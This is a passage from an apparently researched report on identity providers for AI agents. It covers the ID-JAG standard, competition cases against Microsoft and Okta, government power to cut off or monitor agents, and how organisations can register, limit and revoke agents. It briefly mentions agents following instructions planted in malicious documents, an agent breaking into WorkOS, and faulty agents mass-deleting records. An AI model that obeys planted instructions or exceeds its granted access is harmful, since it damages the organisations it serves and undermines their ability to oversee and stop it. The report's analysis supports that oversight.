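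An independent tester could settle much of this cheaply by having an administrator set up Copilot and an outside agent for the same task, and recording the steps, the permissions offered and any refusals. Repeating the test every few months would show whether any gap between the two was growing.

Under Microsoft's and Okta's published prices, the customer pays, not the makers of competing agents. A provider could start charging those makers, perhaps for each ID-JAG it signs. At one cent each, an agent that renewed its access to ten tools every hour would cost $2.40 a day, compared with 10 cents if its tokens lasted 24 hours. Companies would then have a financial reason to choose long-lived tokens, which take longer to revoke.

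### The cost of leaving

A company that changes identity provider must register each of its AI agents with the new provider and set each tool to trust the new provider's signature. In some tools, it will also have to match accounts to employees again. A company with 20 agents and 50 tools would have to set up 20 registrations, 50 trust settings and up to 1,000 permissions, one for each pair of agent and tool. Rules that apply to whole groups of staff or tools reduce the work.

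Switching costs allow the provider to raise its prices. If switching would cost a customer €300,000 and the customer plans five years ahead, the provider can charge up to about €60,000 a year more than a competitor before switching saves the customer money. For a company with 1,000 employees that pays €156,000 a year for Agent 365, that would be a 38% increase.

The ID-JAG standard makes it easier to switch providers, because a tool that accepts ID-JAGs from one provider should need only new settings to accept them from another. Microsoft's agent identities are harder to move because they are tied to its own tenants and blueprints, so an agent would need a new identity with another provider.

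Nobody has published the cost of moving a company's agents to another identity provider, and few companies have had agent identities long enough to try. The evidence on switching covers Microsoft's business software as a whole. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength in that market to the barriers customers face when they switch.

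### What a provider can learn from its logs

An identity provider can see which products are growing by combining access logs from thousands of customers. If a start-up's issue tracker appeared in 200 customers' logs in January and 800 in June, a provider that sold its own tracker would have early warning of a competitor and a list of customers to approach.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft or Okta has used its logs in this way, and contracts or privacy law may forbid it. The European Commission addressed a similar concern in 2022, when it accepted Amazon's promise not to use independent sellers' private data to guide its own retail business. In May 2026 the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* asked for evidence on companies that control "key data flows, signals or telemetry" across connected products. Such data could include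 login records.

### Who writes the standard

The ID-JAG began at Okta, which introduced its protocol, Cross App Access, in June 2025. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted it in September, and MCP incorporated it in November, according to Okta. Of the draft's three authors, Parecki works at Okta and Campbell at Ping Identity. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* (2025) predicted that identity providers such as Okta would become "the control plane for the AI enterprise".

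The companies that employ the IETF draft's authors benefit from its design, which puts identity providers in the middle. The draft assumes that a company has an identity provider that its tools already trust. An organisation that prefers to leave each decision to the employee or the tool has to use the ordinary consent screen.

The authors do not control how others use the standard. Anyone can read and comment on an IETF draft, and competitors can build on it. Each tool also makes the final decision on access. Okta's clearest advantage was time, since it had scheduled early access to its own version for January 2026, five months before the MCP extension became stable. Such a head start is a normal reward for doing the work first, provided that competitors can catch up.

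Okta is also building influence outside the standards bodies. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) describes a group that includes Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The group plans to publish a reference architecture and make its members' security controls work together. If large customers copied that architecture into their purchasing requirements, which has not happened yet, smaller suppliers might have to follow a design they did not help write.

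### Has the market opened since June 2026?

When enterprise-managed authorisation became stable in June 2026, Okta was the only identity provider that supported it. If the standard is as open as intended, other providers should be able to support it quickly and work with the same tools.

| Role | Support at launch in June | Additions since |
|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Okta | Keycloak, experimentally; Okta now accepts agents from Ping, Descope and Oracle |
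| AI applications | Claude and Visual Studio Code | None reported |
| Tools | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase | Datadog, Notion and Slack, with Exa, Miro and Zoom due to follow |

The launch list comes from the Model Context Protocol project, and the later tools come from WorkOS. Tools joined quickly, but identity providers have been much slower to join. This matters because a tool's developers will naturally test the most popular provider first, which gives customers another reason to choose that provider.

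Microsoft supports the extension in Visual Studio Code, its code editor, but customers have had difficulty using it with Entra, Microsoft's identity service. *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, a feature request from such customers, records that Atlassian's documentation covered only Okta and that the company had not formally tested Entra. Microsoft may be slow because it prefers its own agent identity system, or Atlassian may simply have started with Okta.

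Keycloak is the most important newcomer for anyone who wants to avoid depending on a supplier, because companies can run the open-source software themselves. Its July release added partial, experimental support for ID-JAGs (Keycloak, 2026). The project's guide warns against using the feature in production, so Keycloak is not yet a substitute for Okta.

Okta's move in November is harder to judge. According to Okta, companies could already keep their employees' accounts with Entra, Ping or others in May while Okta managed their agents. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) reports that the agents' identities can now also stay with another provider, as long as that provider supports Cross App Access. The article names Ping, Descope and Oracle, but not Microsoft.

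When a company that uses Okta buys a firm with a different identity provider, its IT staff can set up trust between the two providers, copy the new employees' accounts into Okta and register their agents there. When an agent needs an application that Okta protects, it presents a token from its own provider. Okta checks the token and issues a short-lived one with narrower permissions. Okta also logs both the employee and the agent, and lets the buyer stop the agent from getting new access.

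Using Okta with another firm's login system saves the buyer from replacing that system, and it shows that competing providers can exchange credentials. But Okta still makes the final decision and keeps the log, so agents that previously did not need Okta now have to go through it. A better sign of an open market would be a company using Ping or Entra to give Claude access to Figma or Slack without any Okta product.

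### Applying the antitrust tests

Competition authorities start by defining the market, asking which products customers would switch to if one supplier raised its price by 5 or 10%. If an identity provider raised its price, a company could move its agents back to stored keys or consent screens. Because much agent access still works that way, an authority would find it hard to show today that agent authorisation by identity providers is a separate market. This will become easier if auditors and insurers start to reject stored keys, because customers will then have fewer alternatives.

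Market power means being able to raise prices or worsen a product without losing many customers. No published figures show that any provider has this power over agent authorisation. If Microsoft has it, it is more likely to come from office software. Tying law covers cases where a company uses strength in one product to push customers towards another.

To prove tying, an authority generally has to show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power in the first, that customers cannot buy the first without the second, and that competition suffers. Identity software is a separate product, since Okta and Ping sell it on its own.

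The dispute is over whether customers have to take Entra. The Information reports that Microsoft does not let Office 365 customers replace it with a competitor's product, while Microsoft told the CMA that Microsoft 365 is one of the main services people log in to through Okta. Both can be true because Okta can verify the employee's identity while Entra still issues the token that opens the mailbox. A customer that adds a competitor therefore still has to keep Entra, and pays for both.

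The same applies to an agent that reads a Microsoft mailbox. A tying claim about Entra is therefore plausible, but one about Agent 365 is weaker, because customers can refuse it and still use their email. SAMexpert, which advises companies on software licences, presents the Entra arrangement as a classic antitrust violation, but no authority has ruled that it is one. In an earlier case against Microsoft, a US appeals court ruled in 2001 that bundling with platform software is not automatically illegal and that courts must weigh the benefits of integration against the harm.

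A refusal to deal is a decision not to supply a competitor. If the competitor cannot do business without what was refused, lawyers sometimes call it an essential facility. US courts rarely force a company to share, though EU courts are somewhat more willing. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled against Google over its in-car system, Android Auto. It held that refusing to let a competitor's app connect to a platform built for outside apps can be illegal even if the competitor could survive without that access.

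Like Android Auto, Entra is open to outside applications, so Microsoft would take a legal risk in Europe if it refused to admit a competitor's agents. A complaint would be harder to win in the US. The agent's maker could also find customers that use other identity providers, except for work that needs email and files held in Microsoft's services.

The EU has intervened over Microsoft's login systems before. In 2004 the European Commission ordered the company to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their servers work with Windows, including its system for managing users and groups. An EU court upheld the order in 2007.

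Foreclosure means shutting competitors out of enough of the market to weaken them. If 60% of companies bought agent identity in a bundle, and a quarter of those would otherwise have chosen a competitor, the bundle would close off 15% of the market. The US court in the 2001 Microsoft case wrote that exclusive contracts usually have to close off roughly 40% to 50% to break one of the main antitrust laws, although a monopolist can break another with less. Okta's growing sales of agent products suggest that any foreclosure so far is limited, but a competitor can keep growing while losing many customers it would otherwise have won.

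### Lower cost, better security and customer choice

Microsoft's main defence is that many customers prefer one supplier. A school or small business without a security team may reasonably want its email, logins and agent controls to work together from the first day. The CMA accepts that integration can improve security and performance.

The security argument is strongest against stored keys and badly run servers, but it does not show that a provider with a captive market will make careful choices. ProPublica reported that Microsoft managers rejected a fix for a flaw connected with the SolarWinds hack because it would have added friction for users while Microsoft was competing fiercely for identity customers. Microsoft said it had reviewed the issue several times and weighed the disruption to customers against the risk. In this case the pressure came from competition, so more competitors would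 not necessarily have led to a safer decision.

Microsoft cites the tens of thousands of organisations that use Okta, many of them alongside Microsoft 365, as evidence that customers have a choice. Their use of Okta shows that leaving Entra's login is possible, but not how many other companies wanted to leave and found it too expensive. A regulator would need to know what share of Microsoft 365 customers use another identity provider, and what the others would do if Microsoft priced Entra separately.

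Microsoft also argues that AI makes competition more intense, citing how many people use ChatGPT and Gemini. Those figures are good evidence of competition between assistants. But the assistants still need permission to reach a company's data, so stronger competition between them could make control over that permission more valuable.

### Cases in the US, the EU and Britain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that part of it concerned Entra ID, and that competitors had complained about Microsoft's licensing and bundling. In February 2026 the agency sent legal demands for information to at least six companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*. The demands covered Microsoft's bundling of AI, security and identity software with products such as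 Windows and Office. Network World's *FTC broadens Microsoft probe to cloud, AI, and software bundling* (2026) reported in June that the agency was still gathering information.

In the EU, Microsoft has made legally binding commitments about Teams, its chat and meeting software. It must sell its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price, improve Teams' connections with competing products and let customers take their data with them if they switch. The commitments do not cover Entra, but a remedy for agent identity might look similar. Microsoft applies them outside the EU by choice, so the CMA cannot enforce them in Britain. The Information reports that the Commission has also sent questions about Entra to at least one competitor.

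The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and aimed to finish within about a year. It is separately investigating whether the Act suits cloud services, including problems with bundling and connecting different suppliers' products. In May 2026 the CMA noted that the Act already covered Windows. If the Commission designated Microsoft's cloud, whether Entra was covered would depend on how the Commission defined the service.

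Britain's work is the most directly relevant to identity. The CMA's earlier cloud investigation found that Microsoft's software licensing harmed competition between cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that in March 2026 the regulator nevertheless chose, at least for now, not to investigate Microsoft and Amazon's cloud infrastructure under its new digital powers. It obtained voluntary changes from both companies instead. In October the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) said that further action could improve choice, and on 19 November the regulator began collecting evidence on how cloud developers use identity and access management.

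The CMA used those powers for business software in May, when it opened an investigation into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which requires substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA includes authentication and authorisation in its definition of security software, and names Entra ID. It estimated that 20 to 30 million people in British organisations used the Microsoft suite that contains its identity and device security products, which earned the company $1–1.5 billion in Britain in a year.

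Microsoft objects to the CMA treating its office, security, database and operating system products as one activity. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of competition scholars, supports the regulator's approach partly because Entra and its older counterpart, Active Directory, connect those products technically.

On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Designation would suit a young market like agent authorisation better than an ordinary antitrust case, because the CMA has to look at least five years ahead and can impose rules to prevent harm without proving that any has occurred. It could, for example, require Microsoft to let competing identity products connect on fair terms or to sell bundled features separately. But it would first have to consult the public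 and justify each rule, so designation alone would not change what customers pay or which agents Entra admits.

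## How governments can act through a provider

A government can act on an identity provider's customers by ordering the provider to hand over what it knows about them or to stop serving them. The provider usually has to obey, even if it disagrees.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized interdependence* that networks of finance and information tend to grow unevenly, until a few points have far more connections than the rest. A state with power over such a point can gather information from what passes through it (what they call the "panopticon effect") or deny its adversaries access to the network (the "chokepoint effect"). In their account, the state needs both effective jurisdiction over the point and domestic institutions and norms that let it use that point.

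"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines two cases, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT is the Belgian messaging system through which banks send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials began to search its records for terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. On the internet, US agencies carried out extensive surveillance but did much less to cut off access.

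The United States has jurisdiction over the largest identity providers, since Microsoft, Okta, Ping Identity, IBM and Oracle are all American. It also has established offices for sanctions, export controls and data demands. The government could monitor agents by reading a provider's access log, or cut them off by making the provider refuse to sign ID-JAGs or issue tokens. An order could name one employee, one AI application or a whole tenant, and it would affect agents regardless of which company's model they ran on.

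As in an outage, agents could go on using unexpired tokens and consent screens after the cut-off. Microsoft could block more of this access than Okta could, because it also runs the mailboxes and file stores that many agents use.

### The International Criminal Court

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order that led to sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions bar US companies from serving the person named unless the US government allows it.

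Court staff gave the first account of what followed. In an Associated Press report of 15 May, which De Martin (2025) reposted in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, they said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Banks in Britain, his home country, had also blocked his accounts. heise online's *Criminal Court* described the court as virtually paralysed.

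Microsoft's account is different. On 28 May Microsoft (2025) told Danish journalists that it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated the denial in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the matter to the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee and asked for a correction. The company maintains that the court decides on its own users' access.

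Both accounts could be largely true. Microsoft's denial is about services to the court, which is its customer, while the staff were complaining about one man's account. It is unclear who disabled that account, because the public evidence consists of conflicting statements from the staff and the company. For Khan, it made little difference who did it. If the court disabled the account because Microsoft could not lawfully serve him, the sanctions still had their effect, and Microsoft could truthfully deny having suspended its customer.

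The distinction also weakens Microsoft's April 2025 promise to European customers to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Disconnecting one official would probably not count as suspending operations.

Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* reports that the next round of sanctions named four of the court's judges. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from the German state-owned company Zendis.

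Khan could get a new email address from another supplier, but he could not have replaced his login that way, because a court's case-file system accepts logins only from the identity provider the court has chosen. Had he used AI agents, losing his account would also have stopped every agent that worked on his behalf, since each ID-JAG names a person. Agents with their own identities would have kept running, at least until a lawyer questioned whether they were serving a sanctioned person. A European provider would have removed the most direct route for US pressure, but companies outside the US may also cut off people the US has sanctioned, as the British banks did.

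### The order to withdraw two AI models

A US government order has already led a supplier to shut off AI models worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale (Small Wars Journal, *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

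The government did not publish the order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security) concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) raises another legal doubt, because the order applied technology-transfer rules to people who were only using the technology.

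The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, including reporting malicious activity to the US government, and notes that the department can reimpose the restrictions. The government's power to cut off access thus helped it obtain information, so a government that holds one of Farrell and Newman's two powers may be able to bargain for the other. On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published its framework.

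An identity provider could obey a narrower order much more precisely than Anthropic could. Entra and Okta store each user's organisation, and often their country and job, because employers supply those details. They may not store nationality, but employers could add it. Employers may do so anyway, because *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of AI users.

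More precisely targeted orders would spare bystanders, but they would also make the power easier to use. The June shutdown became world news within hours, and the controls lasted 18 days. If the US ordered a provider to cut off a single ministry or company, perhaps nobody outside that organisation would find out.

An identity provider would also be harder to replace than a model. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's that evening. An organisation that lost its identity provider could still use any model, but its agents could not reach its email, code or payments until it had registered them with another provider and set each tool to trust that provider. The government would often have a firmer legal basis too. The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover the use of a model, whereas US companies are already forbidden to serve people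 on sanctions lists.

### Legal demands for access logs

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, has asked British ministers whether they had discussed the US CLOUD Act with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data analysis company. The 2018 law requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in answer to a valid legal demand, wherever they store it. Keeping a US company's logs in a data centre in London or Frankfurt therefore does not put them beyond a US court's reach.

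The legal standard investigators must meet depends on the type of data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended, defines the categories.

| What US criminal investigators want | What they usually need | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details, login times and network addresses | A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval beforehand | When the developer logged in |
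| Other records about an account | A court order, based on specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a current investigation | Which tools the assistant obtained access to, and with which permissions |
| Content | A warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause | The bug reports or emails the assistant read |

No court appears to have decided which category agents' permission logs belong to, but they most resemble the middle category. That would give them less protection than an email, although they can be nearly as revealing. If a law firm's agent obtains access to a client's merger folder at 11 p.m. and to a share-trading system ten minutes later, the log alone could lead an investigator to suspect insider trading.

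A provider can learn about a customer's activity without opening the customer's files. In 2025, Microsoft reviewed press reports that Israel's defence ministry was using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it never looked at the ministry's content and relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Those records supported parts of the reporting, and Microsoft switched off some services for one unit of the ministry.

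Encryption protects an identity provider's logs less well than it protects a customer's files. A customer can encrypt its documents with a key that the cloud company does not hold, but an identity provider has to read each access request to decide it. Short-lived tokens make revocation faster but also make the log more detailed. An agent that used ten tools around the clock would leave 240 entries a day with one-hour tokens and ten with 24-hour tokens.

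A government can get only the data the provider has kept, and an access log doesn't show what the agent did with its access. Since 2017 the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself, and to go to its cloud provider only when that would not work. Providers can challenge demands in court. EU data protection law also restricts them from sending personal data to a foreign authority without an international agreement, which can leave a provider with conflicting legal duties.

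Secrecy weakens the limits on government demands. A US court can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a demand, and intelligence agencies work under separate laws that allow secret orders. Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

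Other governments have similar powers. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from British users in February 2025, after reports that the Home Office had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data.

### Britain after the November outage

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 had a technical cause, but in Britain it soon led to an argument about dependence on US companies. As many as 99% of civil servants use Microsoft for communications (Breese, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*). On 13 November, while services were still returning, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson Lisa Smart called for an urgent government plan to secure Britain's digital sovereignty. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, defines digital sovereignty as a country's ability to control and shape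 the technology it relies on.

The same day, Onwurah complained in the Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026) that the government had been unable to tell her committee how much it spent on digital services or which suppliers it paid.

Three days later Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told the Commons that emergency departments had stayed open and no critical service had been seriously affected, but accepted that a longer outage could have been more serious. Victoria Collins, another Liberal Democrat, described a pharmacist who could not dispense prescriptions and an employer who could not pay staff. When her party pressed for a sovereignty strategy, Murray agreed that relying on a few suppliers creates risks to resilience, competition and value for money. He pointed to £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, £1 billion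 for AI hardware and £2 billion for quantum computing.

None of that money is for logins or office software. Roa Powell of the IPPR told Breese that British policy had concentrated on AI and somewhat neglected older problems, especially in cloud services. She also thought there might currently be no British product good enough to replace the foreign ones. In March, before the outage, Murray said in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2026) that the government was developing a National Cloud Strategy.

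The debate conflated the risk of an outage with the risk of a government order, and the two need different remedies. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, another think tank, recommended spreading critical services across at least a couple more cloud providers. That would help hospitals through the next outage, but if all the providers were American, a single US order could still apply to all of them. A British identity provider would be harder for the US government to command, but it could still fail for a day, as Exchange Online did, and the British government would have power over it.

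MPs had raised the second risk before. At the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) hearing in February, Charlie Maynard asked how safe Britain was with US companies so deep in its defence and government systems, given President Trump's threats over Greenland. Hugh Milward of Microsoft replied that the company's British data centres were "not on wheels" and that the US had an interest in continuing to export technology. But Microsoft could carry out an order to disable an account without moving a server. The government has said little about this risk. When asked in 2025 what the Khan case meant for its own use of Microsoft products, it noted the company's denial and declined to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

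### When a government should be able to intervene

There are good reasons for governments to have some of this power. If identity providers were exempt from sanctions, an arms dealer could keep using agents to order parts and move money after the banks had closed its accounts. Investigators can use access logs to identify who authorised an agent that committed fraud. And if an agent is causing serious harm across many companies, an order to one provider may stop it faster than requests to hundreds of tool operators.

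Even organisations that objected to the June order accept part of this argument. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe AI deployments under a clear and fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict an AI model. The White House described its bans as a last resort, according to CEPA, a think tank.

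A government's power to order an identity provider to cut off access works best against people who use official routes. An institution like the ICC, which keeps proper accounts with a well-known supplier, is much easier to cut off than a criminal gang. Criminals can steal keys or run their own login software. The agent that broke into WorkOS in October used a predictable developer credential, so an order to its identity provider would have achieved nothing. Microsoft would have had a better chance of cutting off the Storm-0940 group, which abused application credentials inside the tenants of Microsoft's own customers.

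A government that uses this power also weakens it by giving foreign customers a reason to leave. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US could switch it off. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Macron and the French AI company Mistral renewed their calls to rely less on US technology after the November outage. Each customer that leaves takes its logs with it, so the US can no longer see the activity of agents it might later want to monitor.

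The most serious objection is that a government could abuse this power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model and refusing it to the other. A government could similarly order an identity provider to disable the agents of a newspaper or an opposition campaign. The centre wants any restriction on a model to come with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. These safeguards would suit orders to identity providers too. The government would also need to tell the affected organisation promptly that an order exists. Millions of people noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, but an organisation whose agents have stopped may see only refused requests and assume a fault, leaving it unable to challenge the order in court.

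## What oversight a central point makes possible

An organisation whose agents misbehave needs the same switch that a government could use to cut them off. An organisation that connected its agents one by one, with stored keys and consent screens, may not know how many it has, who set them up or which systems they can reach. If every agent has to get its permission from the identity provider, the organisation can find this out, set limits and withdraw access in one place.

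### A list of agents and a person for each one

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million program identities that found 144 for every human identity. Most presumably belong to ordinary software, with AI agents mixed in among them. The paper also cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents an identity of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, a tool's log cannot show which one acted, and cancelling the key stops them all.

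Companies dealt with a similar problem for staff by adopting SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets one central system create, change and delete a person's accounts in many others. When an employee leaves, an administrator records the departure once and the accounts close. South describes a draft extension that would do the same for agents, with an entry for each one that lists its owner and groups.

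Removing an agent takes more than cancelling its credentials. South points out that an agent with no valid credentials may still be registered, and other systems may still trust it, so an attacker could bring it back. Someone also has to take over any files or unfinished tasks it owned. An employee's last day prompts this work, but an agent built for a project can outlive the project by years, so the central list needs an expiry date for each entry.

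Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use "identity binding" to mean linking an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. They compare it to car registration, where passers-by cannot tell who owns a car from its number plate, but the authorities can look up the owner. A company could likewise keep an agent's owner private and reveal the name only when the agent causes harm.

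Knowing who owns an agent may not settle who pays for the harm it causes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given, but the judge held the airline responsible. The owner's name is more useful to an investigator, who can ask that person what the agent was for and whether its behaviour was normal. This works only if owners have time to keep track of their agents. If ten people split 500 agents evenly and spend ten minutes a month reviewing each one, every owner needs more than eight hours a month.

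### Limits set before the agent starts

A manager can tell an agent in plain words to work on one project and leave the company's finances alone, but the agent might misread the instruction or follow instructions in a malicious document instead. South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, with rules that ordinary software enforces. If the rules exclude the finance folders, the agent cannot open them even when an attacker has fooled the model.

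Few managers can write formal rules, so South and colleagues suggest that an AI system turn a manager's plain instructions into them for the manager to check. They acknowledge that managers may overlook mistakes in long rules and that attackers could try to manipulate the AI system.

With an identity provider, an administrator can apply one rule to a group of agents instead of changing settings in every tool. But a central rule can only be as precise as the permissions the tools offer. If a file service offers only a "read files" permission, a central rule cannot limit an agent to one project's folders.

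Central rules also reduce the number of decisions that people have to make. If an agent makes 300 requests a day that need approval, and a person takes 20 seconds to consider each, the work takes 100 minutes, and most people would soon stop reading the requests. If rules settle 98% of them, the remaining six take two minutes. South describes a standard called CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication) that could handle those six. It sends the question to the person's phone, and the agent continues other work while it waits.

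Limits are harder to enforce when agents hand work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules under which an agent could never pass on more permission than it has, and the service at the end of the chain would have to check every step. It also recommends time limits on each handover and allows a cap on the length of the chain.

The provider's record of grants is useful when something goes wrong. If it shows that a faulty agent obtained access to only four of the company's 20 tools, investigators can start with those four tools' logs. Salesloft's customers had no such list of tools after the 2025 breach.

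### Stopping 500 agents

Suppose a company has 500 agents, each with access to the same 20 tools, and a faulty update makes them all start deleting records. The company has to withdraw up to 500 × 20 = 10,000 separate grants.

Suppose 500 agents hold 20 grants each, and administrators have to revoke all 10,000. At one minute per grant, the job would take one administrator 167 hours, or ten administrators almost 17. They would also make mistakes. If they missed 1% of the grants at random, 100 would remain. Each agent would have a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of losing all 20 of its grants, so about 90 of the 500 agents would still have access to something.

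That comparison overstates the advantage of central control, because many tools let an administrator block a group of agents or a whole application at once. The company would then have 20 jobs instead of 10,000. If each took 15 minutes, including the time to find someone with the right login, one person would finish in five hours and 20 people in 15 minutes.

One change at the identity provider can stop all 500 agents from getting new access, but their existing access tokens keep working until they expire. The table assumes that one administrator does the work and that a tool cancels an agent's tokens as soon as the administrator blocks the agent in that tool.

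| Method | Separate actions | Administrator's time | Longest an agent keeps some access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw each grant by hand | 10,000 | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Block the agents in each tool | 20 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Block them at the identity provider, with 24-hour tokens | 1 | A few minutes | About 24 hours |
| Block them at the identity provider, with one-hour tokens | 1 | A few minutes | About 1 hour |
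| Block them at the identity provider, which alerts all 20 tools | 1 | A few minutes | A few minutes |

When tokens last 24 hours, blocking agents at the identity provider is slower than cancelling their tokens in each tool. The two methods work best together. An administrator should first block the agents at the provider, so that none can renew its access, and then cancel existing tokens in the tools where another hour of access would do the most damage, such as payments.

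Most agents keep some access well after the average token has expired. Suppose every agent has a one-hour token for each tool, and the 10,000 tokens expire evenly over the hour after the block. After 30 minutes half the tokens have expired, but nearly every agent still has at least one that works. After 54 minutes only a tenth of the tokens are left, yet about 440 of the 500 agents still have one. The company should plan for the full hour plus a few minutes, because an agent that obtained an ID-JAG just before the block could still exchange it for a new one-hour token.

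The central block may not stop an agent if a tool has issued its own refresh token, which the ID-JAG draft discourages, because the agent could keep renewing its access there without the identity provider. The block may also be too broad. An ID-JAG names an application and a person but may not name the agent, so if the 500 faulty agents run in the same application as 1,500 healthy ones, the administrator may have to stop all 2,000 or block the employees they work for. Microsoft's agent blueprints allow a more precise block, provided the company assigned the agents to the right blueprints beforehand.

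Withdrawing access also doesn't restore the deleted records. Chan and colleagues treat undoing an agent's actions, which they call a rollback, as a separate system that each service would have to provide. They warn that users and developers may supervise agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Signals that shorten the delay

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to tell tools that someone's access has changed, so they do not have to wait for tokens to expire. When an administrator disables an account, the identity provider signs a short message and sends it to every subscribed tool. Each tool checks the signature, finds the account the message refers to, and cancels that account's tokens. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation uses the same idea.

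South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let the provider send a tool a direct instruction, such as "Unauthorize", to end one account's sessions. When the provider only shares a signal, each tool decides how to respond, so one might cancel tokens while another only asks for a new login. Commands leave less room for such differences but give the provider more power over the tool.

The benefit depends on how many tools take part and which ones. If 15 of the 20 tools act on signals, 7,500 of the 10,000 tokens stop working within minutes, and the other 2,500 last until they expire. If the payment system is among the other five tools, the company's most serious exposure remains until those tokens expire. Signals can also get lost or arrive late, so a short token lifetime is still useful as a backstop.

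The tool also needs a record of which tokens belong to the faulty agent. If it records only the employee the agent worked for, it might have to log the employee out too.

South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem when agents pass permissions to one another. Some newer kinds of token let an agent make a copy with narrower permissions for a helper without contacting the server that issued the original. This is fast and works during an outage, but the issuer has no list of the copies, so it cannot easily cancel them. One remedy is to limit how many times a token can be used, as well as how long it lasts. A token good for 20 payments limits a runaway agent to 20, whether it makes them in a day or in two seconds.

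### What identity controls miss

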